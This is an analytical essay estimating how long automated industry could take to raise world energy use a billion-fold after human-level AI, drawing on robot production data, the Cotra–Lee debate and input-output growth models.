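# From human-level AI to a billion-fold increase in energy use: how long the industrial ramp-up could take

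## The starting point, the end point and the thirty doublings between

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of fast, accelerating growth in which automated industry builds more automated industry. Robots and other machines build mines, factories and power plants, which are used to produce more robots and machines, so growth doesn't depend on a growing human workforce. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, describe this process in *The industrial explosion* (2025). They distinguish it from the better-known intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. An intelligence explosion could run largely on software and computer chips, whereas the speed of an industrial explosion depends on how long it takes to build physical things.

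Opinions on that speed differ widely. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. He disagrees, and in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) he calculated from US industrial statistics that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. An earlier review of the arguments, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even and warned against confidence in either direction.

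Few people have worked in public on the narrower question of how long such growth would take to multiply the world's energy use by a billion. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI complained that forecasters think hard about how capable AI will become but hardly at all about how long AI would take to complete particular feats of engineering. The only public analysis of this kind that the group could name was Binder's work on energy production.

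### Where the clock starts

The starting point is cognitive automation, when AI systems do most of the work that people now do at a computer, at a cost competitive with human labor. Cost matters because a system that replaced an engineer for ten times the engineer's salary would change very little. Binder uses nearly the same definition for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a narrower threshold, parity between AI and people, which is reached once AI systems can collectively do almost all the cognitive work in research. Parity in research could come before or after AI takes over accounting and customer service, so estimates that count from one starting point do not apply exactly to the other.

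There is a lag between AI being able to do a job and being used to do it. The total ramp-up time includes this lag for construction sites and steelworks, but not for office work, where it comes before the starting point.

When AI first automates cognitive work, people still drive the excavators, wire the substations and load the furnaces. Full automation, in which AI and machines do all the cognitive and physical work that industrial production needs, comes later. Davidson and Hadshar expect an intermediate stage in which people do manual work under detailed guidance from AI. Binder thinks the step from cognitive to full automation is short in principle, since an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. But he agrees that the factories and machines for automated production do not yet exist.

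The starting point also doesn't assume superintelligence, which 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes as AI that is more capable than humans at basically every cognitive task. Binder's basic calculation leaves out both superintelligence and all new technology. Epoch AI gives a good reason for this approach. Nobody knows how to model a superintelligence, but if a billion AI workers at the level of human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. An estimate based on human-level AI is therefore an upper limit on the time needed as far as AI's abilities are concerned, though law or human choice could still cause longer delays. Superintelligence might well arrive during the ramp-up, since in the scenarios that 80,000 Hours collects, an intelligence explosion lasts anywhere from a few months to twenty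 years.

### Why energy and not GDP

Growth forecasts usually use real gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces, corrected for inflation. Under full automation this figure can be badly misleading. Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth rates of different kinds of output, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose machine-made goods double every year while everything else grows by 2%. If people spend half their money on machine-made goods, measured growth is about 51% a year. If those goods then become so cheap that they take only a twentieth of spending, measured growth drops to about 7%, even though their output still doubles every year.

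Epoch AI accepts that, in an extreme case, an economy could automate completely, grow explosively in every intuitive sense, and still record a fall in real GDP growth. The economist Philip Trammell argues more broadly that because GDP tracks prosperity well across regions at a single time, or within one region over a short period, people have wrongly come to treat it as a close measure of economic and technological progress in general.

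Binder avoids the problem by counting physical output. Energy is an even simpler physical measure, because it has a single unit whose meaning does not change with prices. As Binder points out in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, every physical process consumes energy, including building the equipment that supplies it. Energy use can also be compared directly with natural quantities such as the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

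Energy use is also an imperfect measure because efficiency changes. Over the past 75 years world energy demand rose six-fold while the world economy grew 14-fold, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), so each unit of output now takes less than half the energy it did. The usual statistics also count the energy in fuel before power stations and engines lose much of it, a convention that Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* criticises for inflating the importance of fossil fuels. The think tank Ember, in its foreword to the Energy Institute's review, estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. If an electrified economy somehow recovered all of it, the same supply would do three times the work, a gain of 1.6 doublings in useful energy that the headline figure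 would miss. That error is tolerable over thirty doublings, though it would spoil the measure over one or two.

### The scale of a billion-fold increase

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts. This figure covers commercially traded fuels (Our World in Data, 2026), so it omits most of the firewood, dung and crop waste that poorer households burn, which add roughly another terawatt. The total is therefore about 20 TW, slightly above the 18 TW that Binder starts from.

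Older totals can look higher than newer ones because the accounting has changed. Under the former "substitution method", which Our World in Data describes, statisticians divided electricity from solar, wind or nuclear plants by the efficiency of a typical fuel-burning plant, around 40%, so 100 units of solar electricity were counted as 250. This has little effect on the argument, because starting from 18 TW instead of 20 TW changes the count by about a seventh of one doubling.

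| Level of energy use | Power (watts) | Multiple of today's use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use, 2025 | 2×10¹³ | 1 | 0 |
| Solar power from all land | 6×10¹⁵ | about 300 | about 8 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7×10¹⁷ | about 8,500 | about 13 |
| The end point | 2×10²² | 1 billion | about 30 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8×10²⁶ | about 19 trillion | about 44 |

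The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the multiple, so thirty doublings give a multiple of 1.07 billion. The second row comes from Binder's design for covering the land with panels. For the third row, Davidson and Hadshar round the sunlight up to 2×10¹⁷ watts and conclude that the Earth has room for a thousand-fold to ten-thousand-fold increase. The thousand-fold rise in energy use that forecasters debated in 2023 is ten doublings, a third of the thirty needed for a billion-fold rise.

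The last seventeen of the thirty doublings come after energy use equals all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the later part of the ramp-up has to happen in space. The end point is still only about 1/19,000 of the Sun's output, so a Dyson swarm (a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting a star) could supply it by capturing that fraction of the Sun's light, before conversion losses.

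The exact end point makes little difference to the number of doublings. Each doubling adds as much capacity as already exists, so half of the final total appears only in the last step. Raising the goal from a one-billion-fold to a two-billion-fold increase would add just one doubling.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by a fraction *r* each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *r*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is 0.69. Binder quotes continuous growth rates, which assume that growth compounds at every instant. The doubling time is then 0.69 divided by the rate, so a rate of 0.8 per year gives about ten months. The two formulas nearly agree at small percentages, but at 30% a year, yearly compounding gives 2.6 years and continuous compounding gives 2.3.

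If the rate stays constant, the time to any target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings.

| Constant growth, compounded yearly | Doubling time | Time to 300 times | Time to 8,500 times | Time to a billion times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 290 years | 460 years | 1,050 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 22 years | 34 years | 79 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 8 years | 13 years | 30 years |

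GDP per person in the richest economies has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1900, according to an earlier report by Davidson for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson reserves the term "explosive growth" for rates above 30%. The same 30% rate appears in Epoch AI's modelling, cited by 80,000 Hours, of an economy able to build general-purpose robots for under $10,000 each. These are rates of economic growth, which the table applies to energy. Even at 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, a billion-fold increase in energy use would take about 79 years. Binder's yearly doubling would take thirty years, if it began immediately and never slowed.

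### What the historical record can and cannot settle

Recorded world energy use has never grown at close to such rates. Our World in Data charts consumption back to 1800, joining Vaclav Smil's historical estimates to the Energy Institute's modern figures. In an older edition of the series, consumption was about 5,700 terawatt-hours in 1800, 10,700 in 1890, 22,900 in 1940, 41,800 in 1960, 85,900 in 1978 and 172,500 in 2018. It roughly doubled between each date and the next, making about five doublings in 218 years. The fastest took 18 years. At that pace, thirty doublings would take 540 years; at the 1.7% growth of 2025, they would take about 1,230.

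Energy use has never doubled in much less than two decades, even during the post-war boom. Whether this counts against a yearly doubling depends on what limited growth. Binder attributes the limit to labour, because today's economy gains little from building factories faster than it can staff them, and it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. If production no longer needed workers, he argues, the old rates would no longer apply. The historical data cannot test this, because the economy had a human workforce in every year they cover.

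Solar generation grew by 30% in 2025, a rate that doubles it every 2.6 years, while total energy supply grew by 1.7%. People and existing factories can therefore multiply at least one kind of energy equipment much faster than total energy use has ever grown. But solar provided only 8.7% of the world's electricity, and the consultancy Kearney warns in the Energy Institute's review that grids and storage are not expanding at the same rate. So eighteen years does not look like a physical minimum, but a whole energy system may be much harder to double than solar generation alone.

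### A sum of unequal parts

No single growth rate is likely to hold for all thirty doublings. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, because the machines for building an automated economy are scarce at the outset. Davidson and Hadshar think that later doublings of the robot population could shrink towards weeks or days as technology improves. Somewhere before the thirteenth doubling of energy use, industry has to begin moving off the planet, and growth could slow or stop while it does. The total is therefore

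total time = delays + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₃₀

where each *d* is the length of one doubling, and the delays are periods when energy use hardly grows, such as the time it takes to design and build the first capable robots.

Small trends in the *d*s have large effects on the total time. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all thirty take 9.6 years. If each takes 10% longer, they take 164 years. A ten-year wait before the first doubling, by contrast, adds ten years however long the doublings take. That wait would be a quarter of the total time if every doubling took a year, and slightly more than half if doubling times shrank by 10% each time.

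## From AI that thinks to machines that do physical work

An AI system can design a power station, order the parts and schedule the work, but it cannot pour the concrete. The first delay in the ramp-up lasts until machines can do such physical work and there are enough of them to matter.

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons to expect physical work to be automated after office work. Physical jobs are more varied than the office work that matters most, such as AI research. Documents, meeting notes and screen recordings show how people do office work, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather. Finally, a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but manufacturers would need years to build millions of robots, even from a perfect design.

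### People working under AI direction

During the intermediate stage of AI-directed human labour, manual workers would wear sensors, perhaps just a phone's camera and microphone, and an AI system would monitor their work and advise them in real time. The same recordings would help AI find improvements for a whole factory. On a complicated project, AI could track everyone's progress and adjust the plan. None of this needs better robots, so it could start soon after cognitive automation, although Davidson and Hadshar note that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace.

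The estimated gain is the product of three factors. Better guidance would make each worker about twice as productive, better planning would make firms about three times as productive, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives twelve, rounded to about ten.

Output would rise that much only if materials and equipment kept up. Twice as many welders working twice as fast need four times as much steel. A ten-fold rise in energy use would account for 3.3 of the thirty doublings, but better-guided workers cannot get ten times as much power from the existing power stations. They can, however, build new power stations and robot factories sooner.

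Davidson and Hadshar estimate the factor for individual workers by extrapolating from studies of output within firms, assuming that worker quality follows a normal distribution. Under that assumption, someone three standard deviations above the average, roughly the best worker in 740, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. But productivity may have a heavier tail, with a few people many times better than the rest. If AI could teach everyone else their methods, the gain would be much larger than twofold.

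The evidence only partly supports this objection. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) found heavy tails in scientific citations, media sales and start-ups. In one start-up sample, about 1% of founders held 80% of the equity. The spread was far narrower in many regular jobs, where the top 1% of workers produced 3–4% of all output. One reason is that an author can sell the same book to any number of readers, while a bricklayer has to build each wall separately.

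Even so, the figures for regular jobs imply a wider spread than Davidson and Hadshar assume. If the top 1% of workers produce 3–4% of output, they are three to four times as productive as the average worker, but under the bell curve they would be less than twice as productive. Raising everyone to the level of the top 1% would at most double the combined gain, from twelve-fold to 24-fold. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some high performers were lucky and because instructions through an earpiece cannot give workers strength or practised manual skill.

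AI guidance might help most with long jobs where one mistake ruins the result. If a worker gets each of fifty steps right 98% of the time, the whole job succeeds 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 78% of the time.

The other two factors look less secure. Good firms outperform average ones partly because they have better equipment, which advice cannot quickly replace. They may also employ better workers, in which case multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. Doubling the manual workforce might be possible in a rich country with many office workers, but worldwide there are far more manual workers than office workers. Without this doubling, the gain falls to about six-fold.

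### Why capable AI could bring capable robots

Workers can only become so efficient, so further growth needs machines. Binder expects these to follow quickly because remote work already requires the skills needed to run them. Mechanical engineering and animation, for example, require spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects move. An AI that did every remote job would also have to control things in real time and keep learning as it worked.

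Binder also denies that hardware is holding robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great cost. Machines controlled by people at a distance have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and they have also built structures under the sea and performed surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. More recently, developers have trained AI on recordings of people operating robots remotely, and the resulting systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

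This is good evidence that a machine under skilled control can do many kinds of manual work, but weaker evidence that it can do so cheaply. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so those machines never had to compete with human workers. He also expects the work to change. For example, if a factory mounts a drill directly on a robot's arm, the robot doesn't need fingers to grip it.

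### What a robot costs and what it earns

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of someone paid $30 an hour. It earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running around the clock. Over a full year of 8,760 hours, it does work worth roughly $260,000. Most of the advantage comes from the long hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so one robot replaces about four people, and a robot that kept an employee's hours would take six months to pay for itself.

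The price is a forecast for mass-produced robots. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. But Binder says in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because manufacturers build few of them and do a lot of custom engineering. A $300,000 robot would take about 14 months to pay for itself.

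The robot also needs computing power. Binder uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second would plausibly match a human brain. At that rate, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could control about thirty robots. That adds about $14,000 to the cost of each robot and lengthens the payback time to about nine weeks. But the plausible range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of ten thousand, so the true cost could be much lower or higher.

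Davidson and Hadshar make a similar calculation with a $100,000 robot. They start from a manual worker's pay of $40,000 a year, multiply by three because the robot works day and night, and double the result because, with AI directing it, the robot works as well as the best workers. The robot then earns $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. They caution that this is not how long it would take to double the number of robots. A robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because firms spread that cost over many years. To double the number of robots within a year, industry would have to build new factories at the same pace, and the price of each robot would include much more of their cost.

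Breakdowns are another problem. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. In that week, Binder's robot would earn about $5,000, a sixth of its price. If each repair cost more than that, the robot would never pay for itself.

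### How many robots industry could make

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how fast factories could increase robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks. It starts from robot output in 2025 and the recent growth in that output.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of annual output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
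| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years, but the individual figures range from six months to eight years. Denain and Rivière put little trust in the figure for humanoids, because growth started from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They consider quadrupeds a better guide. Customers use these for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers sell them for over 90% less than the American firm Boston Dynamics.

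They then looked for the parts that would run out first. The world already makes enough cameras, batteries and bearings that a hundred-fold increase in robot production would not strain supplies. High-precision reducers are scarcer. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. Factories make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of either type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, some thirty times the output of 2025, even if no other industry uses any.

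More dexterous hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motorised moving parts) in each hand, and if most manufacturers copied this, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surged.

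New factories also take time. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think robot factories in China could take six to nine months if cost were no constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though a carmaker could convert an existing one in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That is a small workforce for a large economy, and AI could train and direct many of the workers.

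To see what urgent demand can achieve, the two researchers looked at wartime production. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, a shock made the yearly growth multiple 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

They combined this with the limits on parts and factories to estimate how quickly humanoids could be built if demand surged at the end of 2027. They consider a rate of 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible, while anything above 15 million would require unusual luck. At Binder's ratio of about four workers per robot, 10 million humanoids could replace about 40 million people, roughly 1% of the world's workforce.

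These estimates are probably too low for a world with cognitive automation, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build robots. But their scenario also begins once capable robots exist, so any years spent developing good hands and durable joints must be added. In Binder's own model of the transition, robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years.

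### Production and dexterity in 2026

Humanoid production has continued to grow quickly in 2026, but nobody has a reliable count, and the highest figure for the first half of the year is about twice the lowest. According to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in that period, while Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100. A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese firms alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, China Economic Net, 2026) attributes its higher figure to the head of another industry body.

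The growth rate of humanoid robot shipments is more certain than the number shipped. *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, in An ninh Thủ đô, reported Smart Analytics Global's figure for the same period of 2025 as 5,100, so shipments nearly quadrupled in a year. Counterpoint's increase of almost 300% implies the same pace, which matches Epoch AI's six-month doubling time. Smart Analytics Global expects growth to slow. Its forecasts of 60,000 humanoids for all of 2026 and 500,000 in 2030 imply a doubling every 16 months.

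Whether the robots are useful is less clear. Industrial and commercial buyers received more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, but An ninh Thủ đô adds that relatively few robots do economically valuable work yet. Many of the factory lines using them are still trials. AgiBot, a Shanghai company that had built 20,000 humanoids by September, told reporters that building a working prototype and maintaining a large fleet over the long term are "entirely separate challenges", according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

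Robot hands appear to be improving. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* describes an AgiBot spin-off's new hand, which has touch sensors over its whole surface, reportedly an industry first. The spin-off has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands of various kinds, so manufacturers can produce them in quantity, but this doesn't show that the hands can do a mechanic's or an electrician's job.

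Production is also concentrated in China, whose firms accounted for more than 97% of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). In late July the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, quadrupeds and related parts on security grounds. If such bans spread, many countries would have to build their own robot factories, and their wait would be closer to two years than six months.

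### When AI could do without people

In the *Asterisk* debate, Lee and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, disagreed about the arrival of self-sufficient AI. Cotra had defined this in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support it, that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. A rapid industrial ramp-up doesn't require self-sufficient AI, since it could go ahead with millions of people still filling gaps in the machines' abilities.

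Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it will never be built.

Much of this gap comes from different views of why today's humanoids are not very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their control software, so better AI would quickly make existing bodies more capable. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have huge numbers of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, repairing small injuries along the way. He argues that without comparable durability, robots will remain too expensive to replace people in most jobs.

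They also disagree about how long mass production would take once someone builds a good robot. Lee expects the move from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable machines to take 10 to 20 years. He points to Starship's simple delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still have not, and to Waymo, which has working driverless cars but needs years to expand. Epoch AI's more optimistic figures suggest a shorter wait. Once factories were making 10 million humanoids a year, they would need ten years to produce 100 million at constant output, or about three and a half years if output doubled annually.

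Starship is an imperfect comparison because, as Lee acknowledges, delivering lunches was not very profitable. A general-purpose robot that paid for itself in weeks would attract far more investment. But even with that investment, engineers could not immediately build a durable elbow joint, and they may need to see robots used for years to discover which parts fail.

Cotra expects a much shorter gap between cognitive and physical automation. She expects AI to surpass the best human experts at every remote computer task in the early 2030s. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode summarised in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, she estimates that AI could then take over running chip factories, making repairs and gathering raw materials within one to two years, at first using human labour to build its robots.

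In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI to take over AI research first, which would speed up progress and lead to systems that learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than current ones need. After that, automating physical production would mainly require installing AI and building enough machines. Her estimate therefore depends on AI improving well beyond human level. If AI stayed at the level of human experts, the robots would probably take longer to become good enough.

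Lee and Cotra are closer on the intermediate stage. Lee agrees that AI could run a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots can do everything affordably, although he hopes people would refuse. Cotra asked whether a thousand such people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, possibly tens of millions, because the jobs that still need a person are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, for example, that person has to be there.

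### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even a perfect robot would need to know what to do. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of specialists know which settings each machine needs and what goes wrong with other settings. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people have learned through practice and never written down. Lee suspects that other industries depend on tacit knowledge too.

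Cotra answers that companies would have a financial reason to train AI on these tasks before anyone disappeared, especially in chip-making, where supply already falls short of demand from AI companies. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experiment. The magazine's editor, Clara Collier, questions whether anyone would bother to train AI on the many less profitable processes further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of those jobs as part of much broader training.

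Lee's example is a good test of whether AI could survive without people, but it is a harsh test of the industrial ramp-up, because specialists would still be there to teach. AI-directed human labour would help with that teaching, because the cameras and microphones used to guide workers would also record how they solve problems. They would not record how tightly a technician grips a part, though. In Collier's summary, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack even the sensors to collect that kind of data. If he is right, better touch sensors in robot hands matter for training as well as for performance.

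### What would change their minds

Both debaters would look for evidence over the next two to three years. Cotra wants to track how good robot hands are, how many humanoids factories produce and how well robots cope with small changes in their surroundings. If robots stopped getting better at coping with such changes, she would expect the robotic route to take longer. She would also like someone to map the whole chain of production behind AI, from mines to power plants, and measure how many people it still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today.

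Lee puts more weight on cost and ease of repair, and he treats the spread of humanoids as an early indicator. If specialised robots spread while humanoids remained rare, he would conclude that people were still doing essential work between the machines. If humanoids multiplied quickly, even with poor hands, that would suggest he was wrong, because factories could adapt their equipment to suit the robots.

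Production numbers so far in 2026 favour Cotra's view. But most of these robots have not yet been shown to do paid work well, and shipment figures do not show how long a robot lasts before it needs repair, which is what Lee most wants to know.

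## How fast an automated industry can copy itself

Once capable robots exist, how long each doubling takes depends mainly on how quickly factories, mines and power stations can produce more factories, mines and power stations. John von Neumann worked out the mathematics in the 1930s, and Binder has applied it to American industrial statistics. The calculation gives the maximum steady growth rate of an economy that reinvests everything it makes.

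### Why a fixed workforce holds growth down

Doubling a factory's machines without adding staff less than doubles its output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put capital's share of income today at about a third. At that share, doubling every machine in the economy with the same workforce would raise output by at most 26%, while wear would double. An economy that invested a constant share of its output would therefore spend more and more of that investment on replacing worn-out machines, until nothing was left for expansion. Rich countries have kept growing because better technology makes each worker about 2% more productive every year.

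Machines that can do any worker's job remove this limit. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek review, people and machines are interchangeable:

Y = aK + bL

Here Y is yearly output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, a is how many new machines one machine can build in a year, and b is what each worker produces. Suppose all output goes into new machines and a fraction d of all machines wears out each year. Once machines do nearly all the work, their number grows at the rate a − d. If each machine builds 0.8 machines a year and a tenth of all machines wear out, the rate is 0.7 a year and the number doubles every 12 months. Each new machine adds as much output as the last, so the number can keep growing at this rate without any new technology.

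This has to be true only of the industries that make machines and buildings. Trammell and Korinek point out that capital could grow rapidly even if restaurants and hospitals still needed human staff, although their services would grow more slowly. Energy use would grow with the machines.

Land and minerals cannot be manufactured either, but a fixed resource slows growth only gradually if its share of income stays small. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that natural resources receive less than 5% of income today. If their share stayed at 5% and technology did not improve, each doubling of the machines would raise output by 93% instead of 100%. Output per machine would fall by about 3% with each doubling, leaving it 29% lower after ten doublings and 65% lower after thirty. But if industry could find no substitute for some scarce material, the owners of that material would take a rising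 share of income, and growth would eventually stop.

### An early estimate and what drives it

In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which machines could replace workers, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In his main example, the world economy grows by 4.3% a year before such machines arrive, doubling every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year, doubling every 18 months. If customers insisted on being served by people in some jobs, so that human labour kept a fifth of its former weight in production, the economy would double every 27 months.

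Hanson's figure is close to Binder's, but for a different reason. Hanson assumes that the price of computers halves every two years and that the cost of machine workers falls equally fast. He also assumes diminishing returns, so that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. His growth rate with machine workers is

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.23 = 45%

where 1% is the yearly improvement in general technology, 34.7% is the continuous rate at which computer prices fall, and 0.27 is the combined weight of labour and computers in production. The divisor, 0.23, is what remains after subtracting the weights of all the inputs that can be manufactured. If computer prices stopped falling, the sum would be 1% ÷ 0.23, or 4.3%, which is no faster than before the machines arrived.

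Hanson's model is weak evidence about how fast today's industry could copy itself. It mostly shows what happens when the cost of labour starts to fall as quickly as the cost of computing. That may be realistic for office work, but a robot also has motors and a metal frame, which don't get cheaper as fast as computer chips do. Hanson also leaves out wear and assumes that new equipment is ready for use at once.

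### The input-output method

Measuring self-copying directly requires knowing what each industry needs from every other. Input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, show this, with a column for each industry. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

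Binder's calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses four sets of numbers:

- x is the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry.
- A is a table of the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the ore in a tonne of steel.
- D is a table of the goods that each industry needs to replace worn-out equipment and buildings, again per unit of output.
- K is a table of the equipment and buildings that each industry must hold in order to produce one unit a year.

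For every industry to grow at the rate g, total output has to cover the inputs used up, the replacements, and enough new capital to expand by g:

x = (A + D + gK)x

Moving the first two terms to the left gives (I − A − D)x = gKx, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. The left side is net output, which is what remains after production has used up its inputs and replaced its worn-out capital. The right side is the new capital. Rearranging once more gives

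(I − A − D)⁻¹K x = (1/g)x

This is an eigenvalue problem. Multiplying a list of outputs by a matrix usually changes the proportions of the list. For a few lists, called eigenvectors, it changes only the size, by a factor called the eigenvalue. In a real economy every output must be positive, and only the largest eigenvalue of this matrix has an eigenvector that meets this condition, so that eigenvalue is 1/g.

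The number 1/g is also how many years of net output it would take to build the whole capital stock. An economy whose capital is worth two years of net output can grow at 0.5 a year.

### A two-industry example

Imagine an economy with only two industries, machinery and materials. To keep the sums short, suppose that nothing wears out, so D is zero.

| Needed for one unit of yearly output | Machinery industry | Materials industry |
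|---|---|---|
| Machinery used up | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Materials used up | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Machinery held as capital | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Materials held as capital | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The top two rows are the matrix A and the bottom two are K. Multiplying the inverse of I − A by K gives a matrix with the rows (0.79, 1.08) and (0.35, 0.63). Its largest eigenvalue is 1.33, so g is 1 ÷ 1.33, or 0.75 a year. The economy doubles every 0.92 years, or about 11 months.

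The eigenvector gives the right mix of output, two units of machinery for each unit of materials. Production at that mix uses up 0.5 units of machinery and 0.4 of materials, leaving 1.5 and 0.6. The two industries together hold 2.0 units of machinery and 0.8 of materials as capital, so reinvesting all of the remaining output would increase both kinds of capital by 75% a year.

Any other mix grows more slowly. If the economy made one unit of each good, it would have 0.7 units of each to spare, but it would hold 1.4 units of machinery and only 0.6 of materials. Machinery could then grow by only 50% a year, and more than half of the spare materials would go unused. An economy with plenty of steel but too few machine tools would have this problem.

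If a tenth of all capital wore out each year, g would drop from 0.75 to 0.65 and the doubling time would rise to 13 months. Without wear, running both industries' plants for twice as many hours would halve the capital needed per unit of output and double g to 1.5.

### Results for American industry

Binder uses American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and adds one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. The private equipment and buildings in the data are worth about $27 trillion. Binder adds $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power stations because private industry depends on them too, and this lowers the estimated growth rate.

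The table shows annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. The central estimate assumes a $30,000 robot body and enough computing power to match Carlsmith's central figure for the human brain.

| How plants run | Labour costs nothing | Robots and computing at central cost | Robots and computing at ten times central cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
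| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Around the clock, with realistic stops | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

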